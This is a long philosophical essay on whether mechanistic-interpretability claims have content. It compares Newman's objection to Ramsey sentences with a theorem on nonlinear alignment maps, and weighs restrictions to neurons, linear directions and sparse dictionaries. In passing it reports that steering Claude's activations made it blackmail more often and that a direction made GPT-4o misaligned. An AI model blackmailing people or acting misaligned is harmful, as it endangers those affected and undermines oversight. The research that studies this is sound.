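Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function at each layer, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that does the task. The result covers the restricted kind of intervention described above and requires five assumptions.

1. **It is possible to list the inputs.** There may be infinitely many, but they can go in a sequence, one after another. This is true of all finite texts, and of images whose pixels have finitely many possible values.
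2. **Different inputs give different activations at every layer.** The network never loses the information about which input it received. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.
3. **Every answer is reachable from every layer.** For each possible answer, some activation at that layer makes the rest of the network prefer that answer to all others. Some language models may have outputs that no activation can produce, but this seems to be rare.
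4. **The network is big enough.** It has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a coordinate of its own in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in every layer.
5. **The network does the task.** Its most probable answer is right for every input.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since the inputs can be listed, so can the activations they produce. The proof gives each activation its own serial number and writes that number in every new coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, so we can use a lookup table to read the "who gave" variable from its coordinate.

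Suppose the sentence about Juana and Kristi produces activation 17 and the sentence about Ana and Ben produces activation 42. With two coordinates, these become (17, 17) and (42, 42). Swapping the first coordinate of the first pair for that of the second gives (42, 17), which no ordinary input produces. The map has to turn this pair back into an activation, but nothing so far determines which one.

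But the pair identifies both sentences, so we can work out that the algorithm's answer is "Kristi". We then pick an activation that makes the network output "Kristi", which Assumption 3 guarantees exists, and define the map to send (42, 17) to it. Small changes to this activation don't change the network's answer, so a whole region of activations would work. No list can use up the points in a region, so every swapped pair can have its own activation, and the map stays invertible.

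The network in this construction doesn't need to represent who gave what to whom. The map already contains the algorithm's answers, and for each swap it supplies an activation that leads to the right name.

### Maps for networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. An identity map leaves the activation unchanged and assigns individual neurons to the variables. A linear map rotates or reflects the activation space. Their non-linear maps were small, reversible neural networks.

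In the first task, each input consists of four lists of four numbers. The answer is "true" if the first two lists match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99 percent of the time. One candidate algorithm compares each pair in a separate step, then checks whether the results agree. Another has a separate step only for the first pair.

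With linear maps, the accuracy for both algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. This removed the drop, which had seemed to show where in the network the comparisons are.

The researchers then tried an untrained network with random weights. Their most complex map reached more than 80 percent interchange-intervention accuracy on the algorithm that compares both pairs, while guessing would give about 50 percent.

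This result goes beyond the theorem, because an untrained network does not satisfy the fifth assumption. By the formal definition, no algorithm for the task can be a causal abstraction of a network that gets ordinary inputs wrong. But every case in this experiment included a swap, so the score did not include the network's mistakes on ordinary inputs. A high score therefore does not even show that the network does the task.

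A third algorithm, which copies the first list and does everything else in one step, had the opposite result. Its accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network had lost information about its inputs, but they found no two with the same activation among 1,280,000 random inputs, and nine repeats gave the same result. When they used only 1,000 training examples, the map matched the algorithm on more than 99 percent of them. With the full set of 1,280,000, it never got above 55 percent, even on the examples it was trained on. They concluded that a perfect map probably exists but is too complicated for the reversible network they used.

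They also compared two algorithms that always give the same answers. Let P, Q and R be three comparisons between lists. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "P or R", then checks whether both that and Q are true. With linear maps, the second algorithm scored higher, especially in later layers, where the first fell towards 50 percent. With non-linear maps, both were almost perfect. Only a researcher using linear maps would have had a reason to prefer one algorithm.

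For the task with names, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They intervened at the middle layer and assigned half of the coordinates to the "who gave" variable. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes. The two smallest models scored somewhat lower after training than before, possibly because their activations had bunched together, making the information harder to extract.

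The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Simpler non-linear maps became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose at roughly the same rate as the model's performance.

These tests used new sentences, but the names in them could also appear in the maps' training data. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, they could not find a working map for the untrained model. For the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear map did reasonably well. This suggests that the untrained model's map had learned facts about particular names, whereas the trained model's map used something the model computes for any name.

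### How far the two theorems agree

Sutter and colleagues present their theorem as a problem for causal abstraction and do not compare it with Newman's result. But the two results have the same form. In both, something that satisfies the description exists because the choice is almost unrestricted and the domain is large enough.

| | Ramsey sentences | Alignment maps |
|---|---|---|
| What can fill the role | Any relation between the right kinds of things | Any invertible function at each layer |
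| What has to be right about behaviour | The theory has an empirically correct model | The network gives the right answer to every input |
| What provides enough room | As many hidden things as the model contains | A different activation for every input, spare coordinates, and an activation for every answer |

Newman's condition concerns the number of objects, since four causes can be arranged in a line only if there are four of them. The corresponding condition for a network is that it gives different inputs different activations, because a map from activations can treat two inputs differently only if their activations differ.

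The comparison is not exact, because alignment maps have to meet conditions that Newman's relations do not. Newman could define a relation by listing pairs, with no further condition to meet. An alignment map has to return an activation to a real network, and the rest of that network computes the answer. If no activation at layer 10 could make a model output "Kristi", no map at that layer could pass the test. The map for each layer also works only on that layer's activations, the variables have to come in the right order, and a single map has to work for every swap. An existence claim about alignment maps therefore depends on facts about the network. But these requirements have little to do with how the network solves the task, and they are so weak that networks with random weights usually meet the ones about activations.

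Interventions don't prevent the collapse, because the map determines which change to the activations counts as setting the variable, and an existence claim leaves us free to choose the map. The outputs after each swap are real observations, but if we can choose the map to fit them, we can count almost any set of outputs as the effect of changing the variable.

Interventions give a claim content when we can describe the change without referring to its effects. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding a particular list of numbers to Claude's activations made blackmail more common, and that is a fact about the model whatever we call the list. That some function of the activations exists such that setting it to a high value produces blackmail is a much weaker claim. If a model can write blackmail at all, some activation leads to it, and we can define a function that is high for that activation.

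For the same reason, a researcher who publishes a particular map claims more than that a map exists. In the trained Pythia model, the map trained on some names also worked on other names, while in the untrained model it did not. The claim that some map works on all these names may well be true of both, so replacing the particular map with a variable removes the part of the finding that distinguishes the two models.

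Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough for mechanistic interpretability without assumptions about how networks store information. Allowing only linear maps would avoid the theorem but could miss information that a network stores nonlinearly.

### Accepting the collapse

Carnap could accept Ketland's theorem fairly easily. He already equated truth with empirical adequacy, and the theorem adds only a condition on the number of hidden things. His variables range over mathematical objects, of which there are infinitely many, so this condition is very easy to meet.

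Newman's conclusion depends on the intuition that scientists discover the structure of the world rather than stipulate it. Demopoulos and Friedman noted that much of the philosophy of science in Russell's time and afterwards gave up that intuition, but they were unwilling to do so themselves. Carnap had noticed a version of Newman's problem in 1928, while trying to define all scientific concepts by their structure, and had tried to solve it by allowing only "natural" relations.

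Accepting the collapse is a bigger problem in interpretability. If any map is allowed, the two algorithms built from P, Q and R are both causal abstractions of the same network. Carnap would see no conflict, because the choice between them makes no observable difference. But someone who asks which algorithm a network uses usually wants to predict what it will do in new situations, such as when part of it fails. Carnap's usual advice is to put such predictions into the theory. That is good advice, but following it amounts to admitting that "there is a map" was too weak a claim.

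Carnap's epsilon operator doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *Carnap Sentences and the Newman Problem*, Gogianu argues that the operator helps by letting people add conditions that are not purely structural, but that it still doesn't single out particular objects. In the construction with serial numbers, the operator could name a suitable alignment map, but we would learn nothing more about the network from the name.

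Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, defends Russell more directly. He argues that calling structural claims trivial does not show that they are uninformative, and that they may be the most we can know. Learning that a suitable alignment map exists is likewise informative, because it tells us that the network keeps its inputs distinct, but a researcher who reports an algorithm wants to tell us something else.

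### Whether Newman misread the claim about structure

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the claim that we know only structure. On the first, we replace every non-logical term with a variable and assert that something fits. This leads to Newman's result, in which the claim reduces to one about how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure that the relations in the world actually have, and the only thing we don't know is which object has which place in it. Lutz considers this knowledge far from trivial.

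The four causes show how large the difference is. Suppose there is a definite relation between them, such as one vibrating faster than another. Before we know anything about its structure, it could be any of the 65,536 relations among four things. Learning that it puts them in a line rules out all but 24, which differ only in which cause has which place. On Newman's reading, the claim was bound to be true because those 24 relations exist, but on this reading they are the possibilities we still can't tell apart.

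Newman would have agreed that this is informative. He wrote that the only important statements about structure concern "a given, definite, relation". He objected that Russell had no way to specify such a relation without knowing something about it besides its structure. So Lutz's reading avoids triviality, but it still needs an account of how our words refer to that relation rather than to one of the many others with the same structure.

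Newman's objection is easier to answer for a neural network than for the unperceived world. Ketland accepts that the objection does not apply if the world comes with its own distinguished relations, and a network arguably does. Its weights determine exactly how each activation depends on earlier ones, and anyone with access can read them. A claim about the structure of those dependencies, for example that one neuron has no influence on another, could easily be false. But the "who gave" variable isn't one of the quantities that the network's design specifies, so someone has to supply an alignment map to locate it. The claim that a suitable map exists is informative only if there is some limit on which maps count.

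## The reply that only some internal properties may count as features

Realists answer Newman's objection by limiting what the variable may stand for. In an ordinary Ramsey sentence, any collection of things counts as a property. A realist instead asserts that some property of a privileged kind, K, fits the description:

$$\exists X \in K\;\,\mathrm{Th}[X]$$

Suppose the doctor believes that a germ always infects whole households, and that the six villagers live in three households: Ann with Dan, Ben with Cleo, and Eve with Finn. Only 8 of the 64 groups are then candidates, because each household must be entirely in a group or entirely out of it. Any candidate that includes Ann must also include Dan, who has no rash, so no candidate fits and the Ramsey sentence is false. Without the restriction, two groups fitted, even though everyone's health is the same in both cases.

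Restricting K makes it possible for the claim to be false, but the restriction itself may be wrong. If germs don't always infect everyone in a household, the doctor's restriction has ruled out the real carriers. So anyone who restricts K needs a reason that doesn't come from the claim they want to test.

### Natural, causal and qualitative properties

David Lewis gave the best-known account of privileged properties in 1983. The members of any collection share a property in the thin sense that they all belong to it, but only some properties, such as negative charge but not "being an electron or a teapot", make things resemble each other and give them their causal powers. According to *Natural Properties* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis held that naturalness comes in degrees and that all perfectly natural properties have the highest degree. If X has to be fairly natural, Newman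 can no longer make up a relation by listing pairs.

Psillos objects that people who think we know only the structure of the world cannot give this answer, because knowing which classes are natural is not structural knowledge. Dewar finds this unconvincing in *Ramsey equivalence* (2016). Mathematicians describe a structure by privileging some collections over others. Addition on a clock, for instance, privileges triples such as (9, 5, 2), because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. If every collection of triples had the same status, the clock would have no more structure than a bare set of twelve things.

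Under Psillos's own realism, set out in *Scientific Realism* (1999), a theoretical term refers to whatever has the properties that causally explain the phenomena people introduced the term to explain. The germ is then whatever makes the drinkers ill, and a group that merely fits the description doesn't qualify. A causal restriction on neural network features can use interventions to apply this test, but it must also limit which changes to the activations count as setting the variable, because the theorem about alignment maps already allows for interventions.

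In *Ramseyfication and Theoretical Content*, Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi (2006) consider limiting the variable to natural, intrinsic, qualitative or causal properties. Dewar reports two of their objections. One is that scientists sometimes discover that a property they thought was natural is really several properties joined by "or". Structural realists want a theory's Ramsey sentence to remain true despite such discoveries, but it may not if it is restricted to natural properties.

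The other objection concerns limiting features to qualitative properties, which depend on what a thing is like and not on which thing it is. This limit excludes "being Ann or Ben", but if every villager looks different, we can pick out the same group by joining descriptions of Ann's and Ben's appearances with "or". Likewise, if every text produces a different list of activations, "has this list or that one" can pick out any set of texts. The lookup table in the proof by Sutter and colleagues works this way.

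Melia and Saatsi prefer to leave the variable unrestricted and add claims about necessity, such as "there is a property that, by physical necessity, belongs to exactly the things that are G". Dewar proves that this doesn't help. If a property can be any rule that assigns a group of things to each possible situation, we can choose a suitable group for each situation separately. The sentence is then true as long as the theory could be right about what is observable in each situation. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, concludes that their proposal effectively requires the restriction they rejected.

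In *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization* (2005), Pierre Cruse argues that the most defensible form of realism based on Ramsey sentences doesn't accept the premises that lead to the collapse. He had developed such a view with David Papineau. They replace only the terms that a theory introduces with variables, and keep every term that people already understood, even one for something unobservable. "Causes" can therefore stay in the Ramsey sentence, which prevents an arbitrary relation from taking its place. Their realism also doesn't require theoretical names to refer to anything. They think the success of ether theories shows that those theories' Ramsey sentences were approximately true, even though there is no ether.

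Mark Newman, a different philosopher from the Newman of 1928, objects that this assumes we can tell which old terms are legitimate. In *Ramsey Sentence Realism as an Answer to the Pessimistic Meta-Induction* (2005), he asks what, without hindsight, would have allowed later theories to take over "oxygen" but not "caloric", the supposed fluid of heat. For neural networks, the objection has little force against "neuron" and "weight", which engineers define, but more against "deception" or "persona", which interpretability researchers usually keep in their descriptions.

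### Dewar's test of restricted Ramsey sentences

Dewar accepts that realists may restrict which properties the variable ranges over, but argues that they still don't get what they want. If a Ramsey sentence captures what a theory claims about structure, then two theories make the same structural claims exactly when their Ramsey sentences are logically equivalent. Dewar checks whether this test of equivalence gives sensible results.

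If the restriction is narrow, equivalent theories can have Ramsey sentences with different truth values. Suppose that according to one theory something is F, and according to another something is not G, where "G" means "not F". The theories are equivalent, but their Ramsey sentences are "some privileged property belongs to something" and "some privileged property is missing from something". If the only privileged property is one that everything has, the first sentence is true and the second is false.

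The same problem arises for the two teams with different dictionaries. One team explained a model's refusals by two features, F and G, and the other by a single feature, H, but their theories agree about every observation. If the two numbers in the activation are the outputs of two neurons, and only neurons may count as features, the first team's Ramsey sentence is true because F and G are neurons. The second team's is then false because no single neuron determines whether the model refuses. People who think neurons are the network's real units will welcome this result, but others will conclude that the restriction treats a choice of coordinates as a factual error.

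The obvious repair is to admit any property that we can define from the privileged ones. H then qualifies, since it is half the sum of F and G. But Dewar shows that very different theories then pass the test for equivalence, even with claims about necessity added. In one of his examples, the first theory is that everything is either P or not P, which is true whatever the world is like, and the second is that everything that is Q is also R, which could easily be false. The second theory's Ramsey sentence requires only that there are properties X and Y such that everything with X has Y, which is also always true because X and Y can be the same property.

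The same thing can happen to a claim about features. Any neuron could fill both roles in "whenever the villain feature is active, the contempt feature is active". Researchers can avoid this by requiring the two features to be different and describing what activates each one. Most published claims include such evidence, so Dewar's example threatens them less than it threatens very abstract theories. But in a long chain of features, the problem can still arise at any link that has no evidence of its own.

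Dewar doubts that a better restriction will solve the problem, because a looser one treats different theories as equivalent and a stricter one treats equivalent theories as different. He suggests specifying when two theories have the same structural content, instead of looking for one sentence that contains a theory's structural content. A plausible condition is that we can translate each theory into the other and back without changing anything. The two teams' theories meet this condition, since we can calculate F and G from the second team's coordinates, and those coordinates from F and G.

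### Whether "natural" is just more theory

A follower of Carnap can object that "natural" is one more theoretical term. If so, we should replace it with a variable too:

$$\exists N\,\exists X\,\big(N(X) \wedge \mathrm{Th}[X]\big)$$

If the word "natural" is also replaced by a variable, the Ramsey sentence becomes "some X fits the theory and has some property N." This is equivalent to the unrestricted sentence, because any X that fits the theory has the property of being that X, which can serve as N. So adding the word "natural" to a theory achieves nothing unless something outside the theory fixes what the word means.

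Lewis replied to a similar argument by Hilary Putnam that X has to be natural whether or not anyone's theory mentions naturalness, so the restriction is not a sentence added to the theory. This blocks the collapse, but only for people who believe that the distinction between natural and other properties exists independently of us. Carnap would ask what difference that distinction could make to any observation.

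For a neural network, we can restrict the variable without settling this dispute. Engineers defined the phrases "is a neuron in layer 28" and "is a direction in the residual stream" before anyone made a claim about features. If the observation vocabulary includes weights and activations, these phrases don't need to be replaced with variables, so Carnap could accept them as limits on X. He would not accept the additional claim that neurons or directions are the network's natural units, unless it led to predictions or was just a recommendation about which language to use.

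In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present evidence that a model has a privileged set of representations that it can report, control and use flexibly in reasoning. This gives "privileged" a meaning that experiments can test. But it would be too narrow as a general definition of a feature, because they find that most of a model's processing is automatic and lies outside this set.

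### Single neurons

The strictest common restriction is that X must be a single neuron. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 MLP neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 MLP blocks. Under this restriction, the claim that the model has a villain feature means that at least one of these neurons fits the description. A computer can check them all, so both the claim and its denial are testable.

We can work out how much the restriction adds. There are 2⁴⁰ ways, or about a trillion, to label 40 texts "villain" or "not villain". A neuron matches a labelling if its activity is above some threshold on all the texts with one label and below it on all the others. Each neuron can match at most 80 labellings, because its activity ranks the texts in a single order and the threshold can only split that order in two, with either side called "villain". All 458,752 neurons together therefore match at most about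 37 million labellings. That is about one in 30,000 of the possible labellings, so a neuron that matches the real labels is unlikely to do so by accident.

Such claims are sometimes false. In Part 1 of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. So for most facts, it would be false that there is a neuron the model needs to get the fact right. The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a claim about a set of neurons might still be true. But allowing sets undoes much of the restriction's effect, because the model has about 10⁵⁰ sets of ten neurons.

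The main reason to favour neurons is that the network applies a nonlinear operation to each one separately. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. In their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, without any extra training. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which suggests that some of the relevant information is not in any one neuron.

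A neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately, are called its "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles have one main function. Another 7 percent or so have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, only about 1.7 percent of neurons could be interpreted in an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, even by the project's most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

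These numbers depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job that grew, but someone else might count two. The share of neurons with a single job also depends on how much weak activity researchers include. So even though we know exactly what a neuron is, the problem of naturalness returns when we describe its job, because we still have to decide which collections of texts have something in common.

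Tigges and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by testing predictions. They list three results that would have counted against neurons: single neurons rarely have identifiable roles, no short description covers what activates them strongly, or descriptions can't predict their activity. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in these experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9 percent. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Its token-by-token simulation of the neuron's strong activity undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

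Two findings from inneratom-ai weaken the sparsity result. First, the experiment left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule, rather than about 8 percent. Second, in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the model had already sorted the tokens among the experts. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

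Neurons may be the right units in only part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models pack extra features into the residual stream but not into their MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and packing features together everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, a restriction to neurons suits claims about what an MLP block computes, but claims about the residual stream need a different restriction.

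### Linear directions

Most work on the residual stream lets X be any direction. A rewritten claim then asserts that some fixed set of weights, one for each number in the activation, gives a weighted sum that is high on one kind of text and low on another. A steering claim also requires a direction that changes the output in the right way when added to the activation.

Requiring a feature to be a direction rules out very little when there are few texts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers. Unless the activations line up in a special way, some direction and threshold will match any labelling of up to 4,097 texts. With 40 texts, this covers all of the roughly one trillion possible labellings, so "there is a direction that separates these 40 texts" is about as empty as Newman's claim about four causes. With 8,194 texts, exactly half of all labellings still have a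 matching direction, and the share falls quickly as more texts are added. Researchers with fewer texts can make a stronger claim by naming a particular direction and testing it on texts they did not use to find it.

With enough texts, a linear claim can be false. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the claim is that a direction shows whether they match. The matching activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the others are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each pair sits at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the pairs.

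*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard 2025) reviews the evidence for linear features. In a network trained to decide whether the objects in two pairs are related in the same way, researchers could not find the algorithm's variables in sets of neurons until they rotated the activation space. Other work has found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and recall of facts. But as Geiger and colleagues note, this work assumes that any relevant variable will be linear. It therefore can't establish that there are few nonlinear features, even though it shows that many linear ones exist.

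Experiments by Sutter and colleagues on Pythia provide better evidence, because the linear restriction distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not. Another argument, common in neuroscience, is practical. If a weighted sum is enough to recover some information, later parts of the system can probably use that information easily.

There are also clear exceptions. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, and Geiger and colleagues describe small ones that learned to repeat a list of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction, which was the same wherever the symbol appeared in the list, and stored its position only in the size of the activation along that direction. The researchers called these "onion" representations because the sizes form layers.

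An apparent exception to linearity can also result from looking for the wrong concept. Researchers who looked for black and white pieces in a model trained on the board game Othello first concluded that it represented the board nonlinearly. Later work found a linear representation of which pieces belong to the player whose turn it is and which belong to the opponent.

In large language models, the exceptions known so far are milder. Some features need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, can lie in a circle. No single direction gives the day, but a plane in the activation space contains them all. When Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had found a causal variable with a truly nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. This somewhat supports the linear restriction, though most researchers had not looked for anything else.

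### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder adds a different kind of condition. X has to be an item in a dictionary that describes all the activations well, using only a few items at a time. The rewritten claim is:

> There is a dictionary of at most F directions that reconstructs the activations to a given accuracy, using at most k directions on average, and one of these directions fits the description.

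This rules out a direction chosen just to fit 40 labels, unless it also helps to describe other texts. The limit on F is necessary because without it, the dictionary could contain a separate item for every activation in the sample and reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single item.

The claim would be false if no dictionary of that size had the required accuracy and sparsity, or if such dictionaries existed but none contained an item that fits. In practice, researchers can only show that training did not find a dictionary that meets all these conditions. Training also doesn't always find the same dictionary, so it is hard to treat a single failure as proof that none exists.

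The usual argument for sparsity is that most concepts are irrelevant to most texts. A passage about the Golden Gate Bridge seldom also concerns division by zero, so a good description of what the model is representing should have few active items. This is plausible, but it concerns texts, and a network could still store information about them in a way that isn't sparse.

Sparse autoencoders can score about as well on common measures when trained on transformers with random weights as when trained on real models, so good scores don't show that latents come from learned computation either. This may be because the texts already have sparse structure, which a random network mostly preserves. A dictionary may then describe the input and reveal little about what the model learned to compute. Some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but the sparsity condition doesn't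 identify them.

### Simple maps

Researchers could also allow any kind of function, including nonlinear ones, as long as it is simple. One way to measure simplicity is the number of bits, or binary digits, needed to write the function down. There are at most 2ᵏ functions with descriptions of exactly k bits, while n texts can be labelled "yes" or "no" in 2ⁿ ways. The share of labellings that some function of this length can match is therefore at most

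$$\frac{2^{k}}{2^{n}} = 2^{-(n-k)}$$

If a function can be written in 1,000 bits and must assign one of two labels to each of 1,010 texts, at most one in 1,024 of the possible labellings has a function that fits. A lookup table for the same texts needs about 1,010 bits, so this calculation does not show that its fit is unusual. The claim that a simple function fits has content to the extent that the function is shorter than the list of labels it reproduces.

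For the same reason, it was informative that Sutter and colleagues could not train a map for the third algorithm on their full set of examples. Given their theorem, such a map probably exists, but their result was consistent with the narrower claim that no map of that size that they could train would work.

Geiger and colleagues give an independent reason to look for simple algorithms. People and neural networks both tend to learn in ways that fit principles of compression, which favour short descriptions. Some networks first memorise answers, then gradually replace them with a general method at about the time they start to do well on new examples. If training favours compact solutions, a compact description is more likely to match what the network learned.

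But a function's simplicity depends on the language we write it in, since a function that takes millions of bits to write in one language could have a one-word name in another. Carnap would regard the choice of language as practical. A realist might reply that a network's own operations provide the right language, so a function is simple if a few of the network's layers could compute it. This proposal is reasonable, and it also explains why linear functions deserve special treatment, since each layer begins by taking weighted sums.

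### How the allowed maps determine what a network represents

These restrictions affect both which algorithm we can say a network runs and what we can say it represents. Geiger and colleagues argue that an internal state usually gets its content from its causal role. They adopt three conditions for a state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. If a network implements an algorithm, the parts that correspond to the algorithm's variables inherit the variables' content. A looser rule about which maps between network and algorithm count therefore leads to more claims about representation.

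Their example is a system that sees two shapes and two faces. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Here are two ways to get the answer:

| | Algorithm M | Algorithm M* |
|---|---|---|
| First internal variable | B₁: do the shapes match? | D₁: do the shapes match? |
| Second internal variable | B₂: do the faces match? | D₂: the final answer, worked out directly from all four inputs |
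| Output | "Yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree | A copy of D₂ |

M* never separately computes whether the faces match, and nothing in it uses D₁. Yet M* can be invertibly translated into M by letting B₁ be D₁ and letting B₂ be "yes" exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree. For instance, if the shapes match and the faces don't, D₁ is "yes" and D₂ is "no", so B₂ is correctly "no".

The translation also works for interventions, but the translated interventions are strange. To make B₁ "yes" in M, we set its value, and the output then depends only on the faces. To do the same in M*, we must set D₁ to "yes" and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that compares the faces. If we allow interventions to change rules in this way, M* implements M, and it meets all three conditions for representing whether the shapes match by themselves. If we allow only changes to the values of D₁ and D₂, it doesn't, because changing D₁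 has no effect on the output.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the looser rule, under which a system implements an algorithm whenever some translation of this kind exists. They reason that the translation shows how to control the system by setting the algorithm's variables one at a time. They suggest that the theorem by Sutter and colleagues could be good news, since it guarantees that such controls exist for any network that does the task, but they concede that the controls may be too complicated for anyone to find or use.

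They think we need a stricter rule to predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child has solved the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child uses M. We would then expect the child to manage with shapes and arrows, because the same comparison should work once the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the variable we found represented at most whether faces match, not sameness in general. A map based on parts that are "native to how the system works" gives us reason to expect success with arrows, whereas a map that someone built for the original examples does not.

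Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which linear maps helped with such predictions. Researchers located the causal variables that a language model used to decide whether a price was between two numbers, and these variables helped predict how well the model would do when the currency changed, for example from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues think this may justify using linear maps, but they expect that the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks.

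Their argument gives the realist a restriction, but one that Carnap could accept, because it only requires a map to make good predictions. This would not satisfy Lewis, who held that a property is natural whether or not it helps anyone predict anything. On his view, a map could predict well on every test and still pick out properties that aren't natural.

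## The demand for a unique feature, and the evidence on whether there is one

Even if only neurons, directions or simple maps may count as features, more than one of them can fit a description. Yet researchers write about "the toxic persona feature", as if there were only one. Carnap allowed such a name to stand for one of the things that fit, without specifying which. David Lewis thought it should name nothing unless exactly one thing fits.

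### Lewis's rule

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, kept the Ramsey sentence but replaced Carnap's epsilon operator with a definite description, a phrase that begins with "the":

$$T = \iota X\,\mathrm{Th}[X]$$

The Greek letter iota means "the one and only". The two definitions agree when a theory has exactly one realiser and differ otherwise.

| Realisers | Carnap | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
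| None | The theory is false, and what the name stands for is left open | The theory is false, and the name stands for nothing |
| One | The theory is true, and the name stands for that realiser | The same |
| Several | The theory is true, and the name stands for one of them, but nothing determines which | The theory is false, and the name stands for nothing |

Lewis found Carnap too cautious about the first case. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. We now say that there is no phlogiston, not that it is something we have no hope of identifying. In the last case, he thought an arbitrary choice of realiser concedes too much to instrumentalists. We seem to understand the terms of a true theory without making such a choice.

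In the doctor's village, two groups fit the theory of the germ: Ann and Ben, or Ann, Ben and Cleo. By Lewis's rule, "carries the germ" therefore names nothing and the theory is false, even though everyone's health is as the doctor predicted. To be true, the theory now has to meet a stronger condition than its Ramsey sentence:

$$\exists Y\,\forall X\,\big(\mathrm{Th}[X] \leftrightarrow X = Y\big)$$

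In words, exactly one thing fits the theory. This can add a prediction. Any group fits the doctor's theory if it includes all the drinkers and everyone in it has both symptoms, so only one group fits only when the drinkers are exactly the people with both symptoms. By using the word "the", the doctor is therefore committed to the claim that everyone with both symptoms drinks from the well, and Cleo is a counterexample.

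Lewis accepted that his definitions add factual consequences to a theory's postulates. He argued that scientists who introduce a new term implicitly assert its definition too, and he proposed testing this by asking what people would say if they learned that several things fit a theory. If they would call the theory false, they use its terms as Lewis described. If they would still call it true, they use them as Carnap described. If they can't decide, the two accounts are rival proposals for tidying up the language.

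Lewis's requirement that a theory have exactly one realiser is demanding, but he thought scientists could reasonably hope to meet it. They need to show only that a theory doesn't in fact have two realisers, not that it never could. They may also use any vocabulary they already understood, including words for things that can't be observed. He would not have been surprised if people who allowed only observation words found several realisers. Adding postulates to a theory lowers the risk of several realisers but raises the risk of having none.

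Lewis also made the rule easier to meet. In 1970 he already allowed for slightly wrong theories. If nothing fits a theory but one thing nearly does, we can treat a slightly weaker theory that the thing does fit as the one that introduced the name. In 1984, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he suggested limiting the candidates to natural properties, which removes many unwanted realisers. Some limit like this seems necessary because scientists have measured the temperature of only some objects, and many functions match every measurement but differ on the unmeasured objects. The same is true of functions that read a feature from a network's activations. Lewis conceded that if science could not avoid theories with several realisers, we would have to accept that their terms refer arbitrarily or not at all.

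Neural networks make exact uniqueness especially unlikely. If adding a direction to GPT-4o's activations makes the model misaligned, a direction tilted by a hundredth of a degree will do so too. Nobody would count the two directions as separate features. To apply Lewis's rule, researchers first have to decide which differences to ignore. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and assumptions leave only one answer, ignoring differences of this kind.

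### Rotated activations with the same output

Suppose a layer's activation is (2, 1) and the next step takes its dot product with the weights (1, 3), which gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If both vectors are rotated by 90 degrees, the activation becomes (−1, 2), the weights become (−3, 1), and the result is still (−1) × (−3) + 2 × 1 = 5.

Rotating by any other angle works too, because a dot product depends only on the lengths of the two lists and the angle between them. If we rotate all of a layer's activations and the weights that read them, the network's behaviour stays the same. But the first number in the activation has changed from 2 to −1, so "the first coordinate" in a theory refers to something different in each version. If behaviour is the only evidence, we have no reason to prefer either version.

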